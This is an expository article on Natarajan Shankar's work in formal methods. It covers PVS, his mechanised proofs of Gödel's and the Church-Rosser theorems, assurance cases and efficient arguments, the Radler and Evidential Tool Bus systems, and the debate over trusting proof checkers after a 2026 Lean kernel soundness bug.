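# Natarajan Shankar on formal methods and assurance cases for AI and autonomous systems

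## Shankar's career and his case for verified software

Natarajan Shankar is a computer scientist who works on formal methods, the use of mathematical logic to establish what software and hardware will do. He has spent most of his career at SRI International, a research institute in Menlo Park, California, where he co-developed PVS, a program for writing and checking proofs. His work bears on AI safety because he and colleagues such as John Rushby and Susmit Jha have also studied how to justify confidence in autonomous systems such as self-driving cars, in which some components learned their behaviour from data instead of following an engineer's instructions. He worked on ordinary software first, where the methods are older and people know their limits better.

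A specification is an exact statement of what a program should do. For a program that sorts a list, it might require that the output be in ascending order and contain the same items as the input. Without the second requirement, a program that always returns an empty list would meet the specification. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a model of a system or program meets its specification. Tests of the sorting program cover only the lists someone thought to try, while a proof covers every list of any length. A proof assistant is software in which a person builds a proof and the machine checks every step. For example, the user might propose an induction on the length of the list, and the software accepts the proof only if both the base case and the inductive step are correct.

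An assurance case is broader. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has stated critical properties in a given environment. For a hospital infusion pump, the claim might be that no patient receives more than the prescribed dose, and the evidence might combine a proof about the control software with measurements of the motor and trials with nurses.

### Two proofs at Austin

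Shankar began in early 1982 as a doctoral student of Robert Boyer and J Moore at the University of Texas at Austin. Boyer and Moore had written a theorem prover whose logic was a fragment of the programming language Lisp, and his task was to use it to prove Gödel's first incompleteness theorem in full. Nothing that difficult had been formalised before. "Failure was a very realistic option," Shankar (2026) recalled in *Beyond QED*, a talk on AI and theorem proving. He received his doctorate in 1986.

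Gödel showed in 1931 that any formal system meeting certain reasonable conditions has some statement it can neither prove nor disprove. Shankar established this for Z2, a system devised by the logician Paul Cohen. As he explains in *The Statement of the Incompleteness Theorem* (1994), he used J. Barkley Rosser's later form of the theorem, which assumes only that the system is consistent. Gödel's version needed a stronger assumption.

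This proof is difficult because it is about proofs. Shankar first wrote Lisp data structures for the formulas and proofs of Z2, and a Lisp function that checks whether a given object is a valid Z2 proof. Gödel's argument needs a Z2 formula about its own provability, so Z2 has to be able to express what the checking function does. Shankar therefore defined an interpreter for Lisp, a program that runs other Lisp programs, and proved that Z2 can represent it. Every Lisp computation, including checking a Z2 proof, then has a counterpart inside Z2. The argument also repeatedly requires showing that a particular formula has a proof in Z2. To avoid constructing those proofs one at a time, he wrote a function that generates a Z2 proof of any propositional tautology (a formula that is true purely because of how "and", "or" and "not" combine in it) and had the prover verify that the function works.

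Paulson (2021), in *Do Gödel's incompleteness theorems matter?*, calls the result the first deep, substantial mathematical proof to be formalised by machine. He also argues that Gödel's theorem does not make formal proof futile. The theorem means that no single set of axioms yields every mathematical truth, but a machine can still check a proof that somebody has already found, and mathematicians can add a new axiom to the proof assistant when they need one.

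In 1984 Shankar interrupted his other work to work on the Church-Rosser theorem, which concerns the lambda calculus, a minimal notation for functions that influenced the design of Lisp. Evaluating a term in this notation means repeatedly replacing a function applied to an argument with the function's body, substituting the argument for the variable. Often there are several places to start. According to the theorem, if a term X can reduce to both Y and Z, then Y and Z can both reduce to some term W, so different choices can still lead to the same term. Logicians took more than thirty years to go from stating the theorem to a widely accepted proof, as Shankar (1985) recounts in *A Mechanical Proof of the Church-Rosser Theorem*.

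Single steps don't have the diamond property, because after one step on each side, one of the two terms may need two overlapping steps to catch up with the other. Shankar therefore followed a later proof by William Tait and Per Martin-Löf and worked with a larger step, which he called a walk. A walk can reduce several overlapping places at once, provided the inner ones go first. Walks have the diamond property, and a chain of walks amounts to an ordinary reduction, so the small diamonds for walks fit together into a large one for ordinary reductions. The Boyer-Moore logic has no way to write "there exists", so Shankar also had to write functions that construct W in each case.

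Variable names made all this harder. For example, a function might accept y and always return x. Carelessly substituting y for x turns it into a function that returns its own argument, because the new y now refers to the function's parameter. After several failures, Shankar followed Boyer's repeated suggestion and one night tried a notation devised by the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn. It replaces each variable's name with a number that counts outward to the function the variable belongs to, so λx λy λz (x (y z)) becomes λ λ λ (3 (2 1)). The proofs he did that night led to the diamond property for walks.

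To get the theorem as textbooks state it, he still had to connect walks to ordinary steps and translate the result back into the usual notation. In his numbered list of definitions and lemmas, the de Bruijn version of the theorem is item 49, and the textbook version, which he named FINALLY-CHURCH-ROSSER, is item 157. So a good part of the labour went into connecting the statement that was convenient to prove with the one people cared about, which anyone who verifies software also has to do.

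In *Conclusions* (1994), the last chapter of the book based on his thesis, Shankar argued that formal proofs are useful because they expose the weak points of an argument and isolate the assumptions it rests on. He did not conclude that machine checking puts a theorem beyond doubt, and wrote that "proofs are not a means to obtaining certitude." He was answering Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis, who had argued that mathematicians scrutinise one another's theorems out of interest and that nobody would take the same interest in proofs about programs. Shankar gave their argument considerable weight and agreed that social scrutiny still matters, but he thought they had mistaken what formal proofs are for.

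### PVS

By the mid-1980s the Austin group had enough successes to proclaim what Shankar calls "Boyer's Theorem", that large-scale formalisation was no longer a major challenge. But it was still laborious. Shankar estimated that 95 per cent of the time went on debugging faulty definitions, false conjectures and failed proof attempts, and existing systems did little to help. He moved to SRI in 1989, after two years at Stanford. The SRI group was already using its own tools to verify algorithms for aircraft flight control, and Owre, Rushby and colleagues (1995) describe how that experience shaped PVS, the Prototype Verification System, which appeared in 1992.

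Provers of the period tended to offer either strong automation for a weak logic or an expressive logic with little automation. PVS combines an expressive language with automated reasoning, and its type system lets each support the other. A type in an ordinary programming language marks a value as, say, a number or text, but a PVS type can carry any condition the user can state. For example, division accepts only divisors of the type "a rational number other than zero". If a user writes that if x and y differ, then (y − x)/(x − y) is less than zero, PVS generates a proof obligation to show that x − y is not zero under that condition. Its built-in decision procedures, algorithms that settle whole classes of simple questions, prove this automatically. Owre, Rajan and colleagues, in *PVS*, therefore describe theorem proving as a part of type checking. No algorithm can settle every such question,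 so users must prove some obligations themselves, but type checking exposes many mistakes in a specification before anyone tries to prove a theorem from it.

The 1992 conference paper that introduced PVS, which Shankar wrote with Sam Owre and John Rushby, divides the life of a machine-checked proof into four phases:

- **Exploration.** The user is still debugging the specification and the conjectured theorems, and most needs to learn early that a conjecture is false.
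- **Development.** The main ideas are stable. The user fills in details and wants to advance in large steps.
- **Presentation.** The user polishes the proof so that other people can read and criticise it.
- **Generalisation.** The user weakens the assumptions and extracts techniques for the next proof. Maintenance belongs here too: adapting a finished proof after the requirements have changed a little.

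A sorting program shows why the last phase matters. If its owner later wants to sort customers by surname instead of age, a robust proof needs only a small repair, while a brittle one has to be redone.

SRI credits Shankar with creating PVS, though the prize for it went jointly to Owre, Rushby and Shankar. CAV (2012), the main conference on computer-aided verification, praised the system's early emphasis on decision procedures and ease of use when it announced the award, and judged that PVS had significantly sped up the use of proof assistants on real problems. The Association for Computing Machinery, the leading professional society in computing, named Shankar a 2025 fellow for work ranging from automated reasoning and formalised mathematics to system assurance.

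### The Verified Software Initiative

In *The Verified Software Initiative* (2007), Tony Hoare, Jayadev Misra, Gary Leavens and Shankar proposed a fifteen-year international research programme to demonstrate that people can develop large, bug-free software by using end-to-end verification. Their manifesto drew on three years of workshops and was published in *ACM Computing Surveys* as *The verified software initiative* (2009). Researchers were to produce a comprehensive theory of programming, a coherent set of tools that automates the theory at industrial scale, and a collection of realistic verified programs as experiments. The programs had to be good enough to replace unverified ones already in service, and they had to stay verified as they evolved. In *Verified software* (2005), Hoare and Misra had earlier set a goal of a million lines of verified code and estimated that it would take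 more than a thousand person-years.

The four authors call a program verified once somebody has proved that it has certain clearly specified properties and is free of certain kinds of error. Belief in its correctness is then "as close to mathematical certainty as we can get". This claim, made in a text meant to express a community's consensus, is bolder than Shankar's position in 1994. But the near-certainty covers only the step from specification to program, since the authors concede that nobody can verify requirements against a customer's informal needs and wishes. Hoare and colleagues also wrote that the project "may well fail". They saw the main scientific risk in the variety of software, which might keep experience with one program from carrying over to the next.

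Its fifteen years ended in 2022. That September, Shankar (2022) reported in *The Verified Software Programme* on a six-week research meeting. It opened with talks from Microsoft, Amazon and other companies, alongside academic work, on subjects such as cryptographic libraries and cloud platforms. So industry had taken up the methods, and enough verified systems are now in use for Huang, Ebersold and Kogtenkov (2026) to survey them in *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems*. But *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) still describes formal verification as niche, because it takes much more human labour than programming. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), published projects often need three to ten lines of proof for each line of code, and verification protects a narrow range of components, such as operating-system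 kernels, compilers and cryptography.

The labour problem has since eased abruptly. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude, in a project with the verification firm Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) gives the size of the output. The number of libraries is more informative than the number of lines, since a machine can write a very long proof of a modest fact. The libraries are already in use, and by the manifesto's definition they count as verified with respect to the security properties proved. Checking that they do everything else their users want would require other specifications.

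### Perfection, given a specification

Shankar states his general position most clearly in his 2023 slides, "Software Assurance: Ontology, Evidence, and Workflows". The slides present joint work with Devesh Bhatt and a team from SRI, Honeywell and the University of Washington, but the broad remarks on verification appear under Shankar's name. He argues that because mathematics can model the behaviour of software precisely, software can "in principle, be engineered to perfection (modulo messy reality) given accurate specifications". He calls those specifications "a tough challenge".

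In support he lists milestones going back to 1989. One is CompCert (2008), a compiler for a subset of the C language. Its developers proved that the machine code it produces behaves as the source program prescribes, so what a programmer has verified about the source also holds for the compiled program. Another, which he dates to 2010, is seL4, a small operating-system kernel with a proof that its C code meets its specification. These are strong evidence that perfection in his sense is attainable for real programs. They are also favourable cases, because the definitions of two languages largely determine what a compiler should do, and a kernel has a small set of operations that experts can describe exactly.

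Elsewhere, writing the specification can be a large project. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* gives an example from pure mathematics, where one would expect specification to be easiest. In the Liquid Tensor Experiment, which formalised a theorem of Peter Scholze's in the proof assistant Lean, a team of expert mathematicians spent a month translating only the statement of the key intermediate theorem. Nobody specifying a program that deals with roads or patients starts with a statement as precise as a theorem.

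Shankar accordingly calls formal modelling and analysis "practical and even necessary, but not a panacea". He defines a failure as a deviation from intended behaviour and a hazard as a condition for a potentially dangerous event. He traces failures to bad design, poor regulation, inept management, inadequate maintenance and improper operation, most of which a proof about code does not address. He also objects to leaving verification until the end. He argues that code represents a design poorly, and that a development process should produce trusted code rather than start with untrusted code and try to repair it, as is usual. The Anthropic project started from finished libraries, the order he advises against, but anyone who depends on existing software has no other option. For new systems, he wants engineers to produce the design together with the evidence for it, in what he calls an efficient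 argument, one whose flaws a sceptic can easily find.

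## Building an assurance case from requirements to evidence

Shankar uses an air accident to explain efficient arguments. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, XV230, caught fire over Helmand province in Afghanistan, ninety seconds after refuelling in the air. All fourteen people on board died. Leaking fuel had touched an exposed part of a duct that carried air at 470°C and ran dangerously close to a fuel tank. Between 2001 and 2004, the manufacturer, BAE, had developed a safety case (an assurance case about safety) for the aircraft in consultation with the defence company QinetiQ, but it missed the danger.

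Charles Haddon-Cave, who investigated the Nimrod accident, concluded that a properly prepared safety case would have prevented it. In a passage that Shankar quotes in his 2023 slides, he called the existing one "a lamentable job from start to finish". He blamed a widespread assumption that an aircraft with thirty years of successful flying was safe anyway. In *DesCert* (2022), from the DARPA-funded "Design for Certification" project, Shankar, Bhatt and colleagues argue that a safety case covering every possible source of failure in full detail would be too complex for any evaluator to check. The Nimrod's safety case drew attention away from a simple requirement that fuel and ignition should not meet outside the combustion chamber. An inspector can check that against the drawings, because any hot duct that passes near fuel without isolation violates it. They advise engineers to avoid design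 features that lack such an argument.

This deals with only part of what Haddon-Cave found. A team that treats the safety case as paperwork can tick off a simple claim as carelessly as a complicated one, though an outsider is more likely to notice if the claim is simple.

### Efficient arguments

Shankar and his co-authors consider an assurance case efficient to the extent that a sceptical reviewer can find its flaws by examining one step at a time, without testing the whole system. They illustrate this with memory. Suppose ten programs share a computer and none may touch another's data. Engineers could analyse every memory access in all ten programs, and repeat the analysis whenever a program changes. Or they could run the programs on a separation kernel, a small layer of software that confines each program to its own memory, and verify the kernel. Verifying it may be a large project, but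 the result also covers programs added later.

The claim about the kernel is also easier to refute. A breach by any program in any product that uses the kernel would disprove it, while a claim about ten particular programs can fail only in those ten. The authors call the range of cases that could refute a claim its falsification space, and they want it to be large. In *Composing High-Assurance Software with the Evidential Tool Bus*, Shankar describes such arguments as "fail-big, fail-easy". This approach goes against the instinct to claim as little as possible, and it has drawbacks. A general claim can fail because of a bug that doesn't affect the current project. Many systems also come to depend on one component or tool, so its trustworthiness matters a great deal.

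The *DesCert* report lists five strategies for designing efficient arguments:

- Make precise claims. "Adequate fire protection" gives a reviewer nothing to test.
- Use models and assumptions that someone can check against reality, such as a stated limit on a sensor's error.
- Spread the cost of assurance over many projects by reusing trusted tools and components.
- Separate concerns in the architecture, so that a reviewer can examine one part without having to understand all the others.
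- Connect the evidence to the main claim by a rigorous chain of reasoning.

Nobody on the project measured how much efficiency these strategies gain, so for now the case for efficient arguments rests on examples and reasoning. The authors propose that, once there is enough data on certification costs, researchers compare the cost of a reusable claim, spread over its uses, with that of a one-off argument. To test whether sceptics catch more flaws, someone could plant known errors in two versions of a safety case and count how many the reviewers find.

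### The eight variables model

A machine that acts in the physical world can fail even if its software is perfect. The eight variables model makes this explicit by splitting the safety claim into premises about different parts of the system. It extends a four-variable model by the software engineer David Parnas.

In a heating system, the physical thing under control, called the plant, is the room. Its state, including its temperature, is the Pose, and the weather outside belongs to the Environment. A thermometer turns the temperature at one spot (Monitored) into a digital reading (Input). The software combines the reading with the occupant's setting (Command), sends an on or off signal (Output) and updates a screen (Display). The heater turns the signal into heat (Control). The model has six premises:

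| Premise | Meaning for the heating system | What can support it |
|---|---|---|
| WorldModel(Environment) | The weather stays within stated limits | Empirical evidence |
| PlantModel(Environment, Control, Pose, Monitored) | The room warms and cools at rates within stated limits | Empirical evidence |
| SensorAccuracy(Monitored, Input) | The reading is within a stated error | Empirical evidence |
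| ActuatorResponse(Output, Control) | The heater responds to the signal as described | Empirical evidence |
| ControllerOutput(Input, Command, Output, Display) | The software responds to readings and settings as specified | Proof, given assumptions about the computer |
| OperatorModel(Display, Command) | The occupant uses the controls as expected | Empirical evidence |

The six premises together must imply Requirement(Command, Environment, Pose, Display), which here means that the room stays within the chosen range. Engineers can prove this implication, because it is a mathematical statement, and they can also prove the premise about the software. The other five premises concern the physical world and the people in it, so any proof of them must start from a model that someone has checked by measurement or experience.

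So an accident can happen even when the proof is correct. In one of Shankar's examples, a vehicle has to keep close to a target speed, and its environment is the slope of the road. If a hill is steeper than the model allows, the vehicle may slow down whatever the software does. SensorAccuracy is especially hard to support when a learned component interprets the sensor data, as in a self-driving car.

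Someone has to write down ControllerOutput before anyone can prove it. The *DesCert* team wrote requirements in CLEAR, a restricted form of English that a computer can analyse. In their example, a microwave oven must heat the food while it is cooking, and its heating element must be off when the door is open. These requirements conflict if someone opens the door during cooking, but a reader could miss this if the two were many pages apart in a long document. Honeywell's Text2Test tool automatically finds such conflicts, as well as situations that no requirement covers, and generates tests from the requirements.

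The team also used ontic types, which are labels that record what data stands for. They distinguish ground speed from air speed, for example, where an ordinary programming language would treat both as numbers. A checker can then reject a program that adds an altitude to a runway length or sends unencrypted data over a public channel.

### Radler and a thermostat

To prove ControllerOutput for software made of several components, engineers need to know how late a message can be and whether it can get lost. Radler, SRI's framework for building such software, restricts how components interact so that engineers can answer these questions. Each component, called a node, runs periodically. At every step, it reads the messages in its mailboxes, computes, and sends the results to other nodes' mailboxes. The nodes' clocks need not be synchronized, but the time between two steps has a minimum and a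 maximum, and every channel has a maximum latency. When a mailbox is full, new messages overwrite old ones.

In *A Framework for High-Assurance Quasi-Synchronous Systems*, Larrieu and Shankar (2014) took this model from the Robot Operating System, a widely used platform for robot software, and proved its basic timing theorems in PVS. In *Design and verification of multi-rate distributed systems*, Li, Gérard and Shankar (2015) then presented RADL, the language engineers use to describe a Radler system.

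A thermostat example, with illustrative numbers, shows how the theorems are useful. A sensor sends a reading every 0.1 seconds, the controller runs every 0.5 seconds, a message takes at most 0.05 seconds to arrive, and the controller's mailbox holds one message.

| Property | General result | For the thermostat |
|---|---|---|
| Message order | Messages arrive in order if the latency is less than the sender's minimum period | 0.05 < 0.1, so readings arrive in order |
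| Failure detection | The receiver can conclude that the sender has failed after k of its own periods without a new message, if k × the receiver's minimum period exceeds the latency plus the sender's maximum period | 0.5 > 0.05 + 0.1, so one period is enough |
| Message loss | Let M be the smallest whole number for which M × the sender's minimum period exceeds the latency plus the receiver's maximum period. With room for b messages in the mailbox, at most M − b in a row are lost | 6 × 0.1 > 0.05 + 0.5, so M is 6 and at most 5 readings in a row are lost |
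| Message age | A message that the receiver uses is no older than the latency plus the sender's maximum period | 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.15 seconds |

Losing five temperature readings does no harm, because a newer one has replaced them. But the mailbox could lose a fire alarm that the sensor sent only once. To prevent this, the sensor would have to repeat the alarm in at least six consecutive messages, or the engineers could give the mailbox room for six messages so that it loses none.

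Suppose the room must not fall below 19 degrees. The controller has to turn the heater on when the reading falls below 19 plus some margin. After the temperature crosses this switching point, up to 0.1 seconds can pass before the next reading and another 0.05 before that reading arrives. If the controller has just run, it will not run again for another 0.5 seconds. The total delay is therefore at most 0.65 seconds, assuming the heater responds at once.

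Suppose the sensor's error is at most 0.2 degrees and the room cools by at most 0.1 degrees per second. In the worst case the thermometer reads 0.2 degrees too high, so the room is already 0.2 degrees below the switching point when the reading reaches it. During the delay the room cools by up to another 0.1 × 0.65 = 0.065 degrees. The margin must therefore be at least 0.2 + 0.065 = 0.265 degrees, so the heater must turn on when the reading falls below 19.265 degrees. By the same reasoning, if the upper limit is 21 degrees, the heater must turn off when the reading rises above 20.735 degrees.

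In symbols, the condition is Δ ≥ ε + ρτ, where Δ is the margin, ε is the sensor error, ρ is the maximum rate of cooling and τ is the delay. The *DesCert* report prints a different condition, (Low + Δ − ε)/ρ < τ, where Low is the lower limit, which appears to be wrong. A larger margin protects the room better but makes the printed inequality harder to satisfy, and whether the inequality holds depends on where the temperature scale puts its zero. The mistake does not affect the timing theorems, which PVS checked, because it is in the informal reasoning that connects them to a room. No machine checked that reasoning, but a reader can find the mistake because the claim is precise.

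The thermostat example is meant to show that specifying even a simple system can be subtle. The requirement "The room stays between 19 and 21 degrees while the thermostat is on" sounds right, but it is false if the room is at 15 degrees when someone switches the thermostat on, since warming takes time. If the room starts at 25, the software can only wait, because a heater cannot cool. A correct requirement has to allow for the starting temperature.

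The theorems also assume that the computers keep to the stated periods and latencies, so the proof of ControllerOutput depends partly on evidence about hardware and running times. Radler generates the code that connects the nodes and adds runtime checks. These checks mark a message as stale if nothing new has arrived since the receiver's last step, which can be normal when the sender is slower than the receiver. They mark a timeout if the message is later than the timing assumptions allow. Both marks pass from node to node by default, so a component can detect that its input depends on old data somewhere upstream.

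### The Evidential Tool Bus

An assurance case for a real product may combine results from a dozen tools, and engineers have to track which tool established what about which version of which file. The Evidential Tool Bus (ETB) is a system for doing this.

Rushby and Shankar co-wrote *Integrating Verification Components* with de Moura, Owre and colleagues. The paper argued that no single tool or method would solve the verification problem. In *An Evidential Tool Bus*, Rushby (2005) proposed a network through which any tool could query the others and get evidence along with the answer. The evidence might be a proof that another program can check, agreement between two solvers, test results or just a user's declaration, "Because I say so". He wanted all the tools to share one logic, at least as expressive as that of PVS.

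SRI then built a more modest system. Rushby (2012) explains in *HACMS Ground Team Integration* that it prescribes no logic or format, and that attaching a tool typically takes a dozen lines of code. In an earlier talk, *Technical Area 4*, he called it "our third attempt, also the simplest". Simplifying the bus made it easier to adopt, but people have to make sure that two tools use the same term with the same meaning. Shankar helped to develop this version and co-authored *The Semantics of Datalog for the Evidential Tool Bus* (Cruanes, Heymans and colleagues, 2014), which defined how it answers queries. In the wider DARPA project for which SRI was using the bus, Shankar was responsible for trusted tools and for combining separately verified components, and Rushby for the top level of the assurance case.

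Users write rules for the bus in a form of Datalog, a simple logical language that originated in database research. For example:

```
prove(File, Module, Property) :-
    sal_file(File),
    sal_smc(File, Property),
    sal_deadlock_check(File, Module).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if", and the commas mean "and". The rule involves SAL, a set of SRI tools for model checking, which automatically explores the states a system can reach. A property counts as proved for a module if the file is a valid SAL file, the model checker confirms the property, and another check confirms that the module cannot get stuck. The last condition matters because a stopped system may satisfy a property only by doing nothing.

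Each of the three conditions calls a tool. When a user asks the bus to prove a property, the bus runs the tools, records their answers as claims and applies the rule. The argument is the record of this derivation, with the conclusion at the top and the tools' claims underneath. A reviewer can follow it down to the individual tool calls, where Rushby wrote that "trust bottoms out", but no further, because the bus does not examine how a tool works internally.

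Rules can also set the standard of evidence. During design, a rule might accept the first answer from any solver, while for certification it might require several solvers to agree. The bus identifies each file by a code computed from its contents, so each claim refers to an exact version. If an engineer edits the file, the old claims do not cover the new version, and the bus has to run the tools again.

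Rushby distinguishes between logic doubts, which concern whether a conclusion follows, and epistemic doubts, which concern whether people know enough about the system and its surroundings. Verification can remove the logic doubts. The bus helps with epistemic doubts only by making the assumptions visible to reviewers, and it records those assumptions without checking whether they are true.

The original code last changed in 2016, according to *Supporting Risk Management for Medical Devices via the Riskman Ontology and Shapes* (2024). SRI and fortiss, a German research institute, later developed a successor, ETB2. It lets several organisations run their own parts of the bus while contributing to one safety case, according to fortiss' *A Tool Support for Continuous Assurance Case Creation*. ETB2 also authenticates claims so that users can tell who vouches for them.

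### A drone and an avionics workflow

The *DesCert* team tried their methods on ArduCopter, open-source software that flies drones. They wrote a new fail-safe component to run on a separate computer, so it would not share the main computer's failures. Ten times a second, it checks for six emergencies: flying too high, flying too far away, leaving the permitted area, losing the satellite signal, losing contact with the ground and running low on battery. For example, if the satellite signal disappears for three seconds, the drone hovers for five more. If the signal is still missing, the drone returns to its last waypoint using its motion sensors, lands and reports its position. When emergencies coincide, a low battery takes priority.

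The team wrote the requirements in CLEAR, generated tests and a formal model from them, and used Radler for the architecture. They also added an independent monitor that checks whether each emergency triggers the right response. The study showed that engineers can produce connected evidence of this kind while they design a component, but it did not produce a complete assurance case for a drone. The team worked in a simulator, left the existing flight software unchanged, and applied their source-code analysis tools only to isolated examples, so the chain of evidence from requirements to code was weakest at the code. Only one of their tools had been through qualification, aviation's formal process for justifying reliance on a tool.

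The battery rule relies heavily on assumptions about things outside the software. The drone turns back when its charge falls to a set threshold, and the team assumes that this leaves enough to get home from anywhere on the route in normal conditions. They give no guarantee for abnormal conditions, though their own examples of why the charge might run low are hard manoeuvring and a leaking battery. A proof that the software orders the return at the right moment would therefore not show that the drone can get home.

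Shankar and Rushby have continued to work on assurance cases in separate papers, partly with the same Honeywell researchers. Rushby is a co-author of Varadarajan, Bloomfield and colleagues (2024), *Enabling Theory-based Continuous Assurance*, which aims to replace improvised safety cases with ones built from established theories. Shankar, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Continuous Safety & Security Evidence Generation, Curation and Assurance Case Construction*, used the tool bus ETB2 to run an industrial aviation workflow in which the *DesCert* tools generate evidence, a database called RACK organises it, and other tools build the assurance case from it. According to fortiss' *Case study Certibus*, the work also extended the method from safety to security by linking each vulnerability to threats and countermeasures. The paper demonstrates that tools from several organisations can keep evidence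 up to date within one process, but it cannot establish whether certifiers who use that process find more flaws or find them at lower cost.

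## Trusting proof tools, and using AI to write proofs

Every claim on the Evidential Tool Bus depends on some tool's verdict, and a verdict of "proved" is reliable only if the tool is sound, meaning that it never accepts a proof of a false statement. In July 2026 Lean, a widely used proof assistant, turned out to be unsound. Ramana Kumar published a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance, and Lean accepted it even though it was invalid. The conjecture states that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Lean's chief architect, Leonardo de Moura (2026), explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the proof exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, the part of the program that checks every finished proof. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the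 exploit to a short proof of "False", from which any statement follows. The developers had a fix an hour after his report.

A sound checker can determine whether a proof is valid, but no checker can determine whether the theorem states what people wanted. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, told an audience in Minnesota that in early 2026 a general-purpose AI rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean and proved the code correct for every possible input. The kirancodes blog post *who watches the watchers* reproduces one of the main theorems, which is about decompressing data that the library has compressed. If a theorem guarantees only that decompression always recovers the original, a program that leaves all data unchanged would also satisfy it. Showing that the program makes files smaller would require another theorem or a measurement.

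### The Kernel of Truth

Much of the automation in verification comes from satisfiability solvers. A solver takes a formula built from true-or-false variables and looks for values that make it true. For example, "(a or b) and (not-a or b)" is true whenever b is true, which anyone can check by substitution. If "and not-b" is added, no values work, because b must be false, so the first bracket requires a to be true, which makes the second bracket false. The solver then has no values to show, so a user who doubts the answer needs some record of the reasoning.

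One remedy is to have every tool produce a full proof. *Certifying SAT Proofs* describes a verified checker for such proofs. The checker reads the formula and an ordered list of steps ending in a contradiction, and checks each step. It then writes out the formula it has checked so users can compare it with the one they meant to submit. This comparison can reveal that the checker misread the file, but not that the formula itself was written incorrectly.

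In *Trust and Automation in Verification Tools*, Shankar (2008) objected that proof generation "could hamstring both the functionality and the efficiency" of automated tools. A programmer who invents a new shortcut for a solver would also have to write code that translates every use of it into elementary steps, and recording those steps would take time and memory.

Another remedy is to verify the tools, so that their answers need no checking. In *The Kernel of Truth*, Shankar calls this "impractical in most cases". The slides *Issues Challenges and Opportunities in the Qualification of Formal Method Tools* show why. The major SMT solvers, which extend satisfiability solving to arithmetic and other theories, have between 100,000 and 250,000 lines of optimised code, and people still find bugs in mature ones.

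Shankar's own proposal, the Kernel of Truth, uses fast, untrusted tools to produce results and a slower, verified checker to check them offline. A tool can give the checker a complete proof, but *Interaction and Automation* (Shankar 2009) also allows certificates and hints. The checker has its own satisfiability solver, so it can fill in missing logical steps.

A small invented example shows how this could work. A tool claims that these three statements cannot all be true: x < y; y < z; and "z < x or z = x". It sends three hints:

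- If x < y and y < z, then x < z.
- If x < z, then z < x is false.
- If x < z, then z = x is false.

The checker confirms each hint by simple arithmetic. It then treats every comparison as a true-or-false variable and runs its solver. The first hint makes x < z true, and the other two rule out both alternatives in the third statement, so the claim holds. The tool does not have to record how it found the hints or write out the final argument.

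| Approach | What the tool emits | What happens to each result | What people must still trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full proof from every tool | The answer and every step of its derivation | A checker confirms each step | The checker |
| Every tool verified | The answer alone | Nothing, since the proof about the tool covers all its answers | The tool's specification, the proof about it and the compiler |
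| Kernel of Truth | The answer with hints, a certificate or a proof | A verified checker confirms what it receives and works out the rest | The checker's specification, the proof about it and the compiler |

The Kernel of Truth moves the burden of trust to one program, which somebody then has to verify with another tool. According to a summary of the project on Grantome, a database of research grants, even untrusted tools can do this, as long as something independent certifies the end result. Rushby's slides for the *HACMS kickoff meeting* describe a plan for a tower of increasingly powerful verifiers, where engineers verify each one using those below it. The tower has to start with something simple enough to trust by reading it.

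Shankar verified a simple satisfiability solver as part of his proof of Gödel's theorem. Decades later, in *The Mechanical Verification of a DPLL-Based Satisfiability Solver*, Shankar and Vaucher (2011) used PVS to verify a more modern procedure. It assigns a trial value to one variable, works out what follows, and, when it reaches a contradiction, jumps back past any trial assignments that didn't contribute to it. They called this a step toward verifying an efficient implementation. *The Kernel of Truth* also reports only preliminary results, so Shankar's early papers argue well for the design but don't demonstrate it at full scale.

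### Small kernels

Lean follows the full-proof approach. Its automation can be as elaborate as anyone likes, because every proof it produces has to pass the kernel. De Moura, who worked at SRI before he created Lean, defended this design in "Who Watches the Provers?", a March 2026 post on his own site. He argued that a stored proof is a certificate that other programs can check independently. After the Collatz episode, some users suggested restricting the programs that build proofs. De Moura replied that an attacker could bypass any restriction by writing files directly, so the kernel has to reject bad input on its own. He considers this separation between building and checking proofs one of the main advantages of full proofs.

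Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, answers that stored proofs are a needless burden. In his tradition, which goes back to Robin Milner, the programming language ensures that only the rules of inference can create a theorem, so proofs don't need to be stored. Paulson knew of no case of an independent checker catching an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Nanoda, the main independent checker for Lean, had accepted the Collatz proof as well.

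Two days later, de Moura gave examples. Nanoda had accepted the proof because of an unrelated bug, which its developer had already fixed in the current version. Meanwhile, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to look for more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught every one he found. These mistakes came from a deliberate search rather than ordinary use, but they show that a second checker can help. It is not a guarantee, since Lean's release notes describe a later kernel bug that led nanoda to accept the same bogus proof.

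In October 2026 Lean began to ship with a verified checker, called con-leche. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Claude wrote the checker and proved it consistent, under heavy supervision by Joachim Breitner of the organisation that develops Lean. According to the theorem, whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so it cannot accept a proof of "False" unless that set theory is contradictory. Some outside assumption of this sort is unavoidable because, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system as strong as Lean's can prove its own consistency.

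Breitner's route to con-leche supports Shankar's 2008 objection. He first had Claude build a checker that justified every step with a proof in set theory. It could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, but Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that it was too slow for practical use. Part of the slowdown was what he calls the "certification tax", extra checking that the program needed only to build its proofs. Proving the checker correct once removed the need to justify each step. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib, about 2.5 million lines, in roughly 100 seconds.

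Con-leche covers only part of Shankar's design, because it still requires a complete Lean proof as input. That is practical for Mathlib, but some AI-written developments now exceed 50 million lines, and de Moura concedes that the current method of exporting and rechecking proofs does not scale to them. The overhead that worried Shankar may therefore return at a larger scale.

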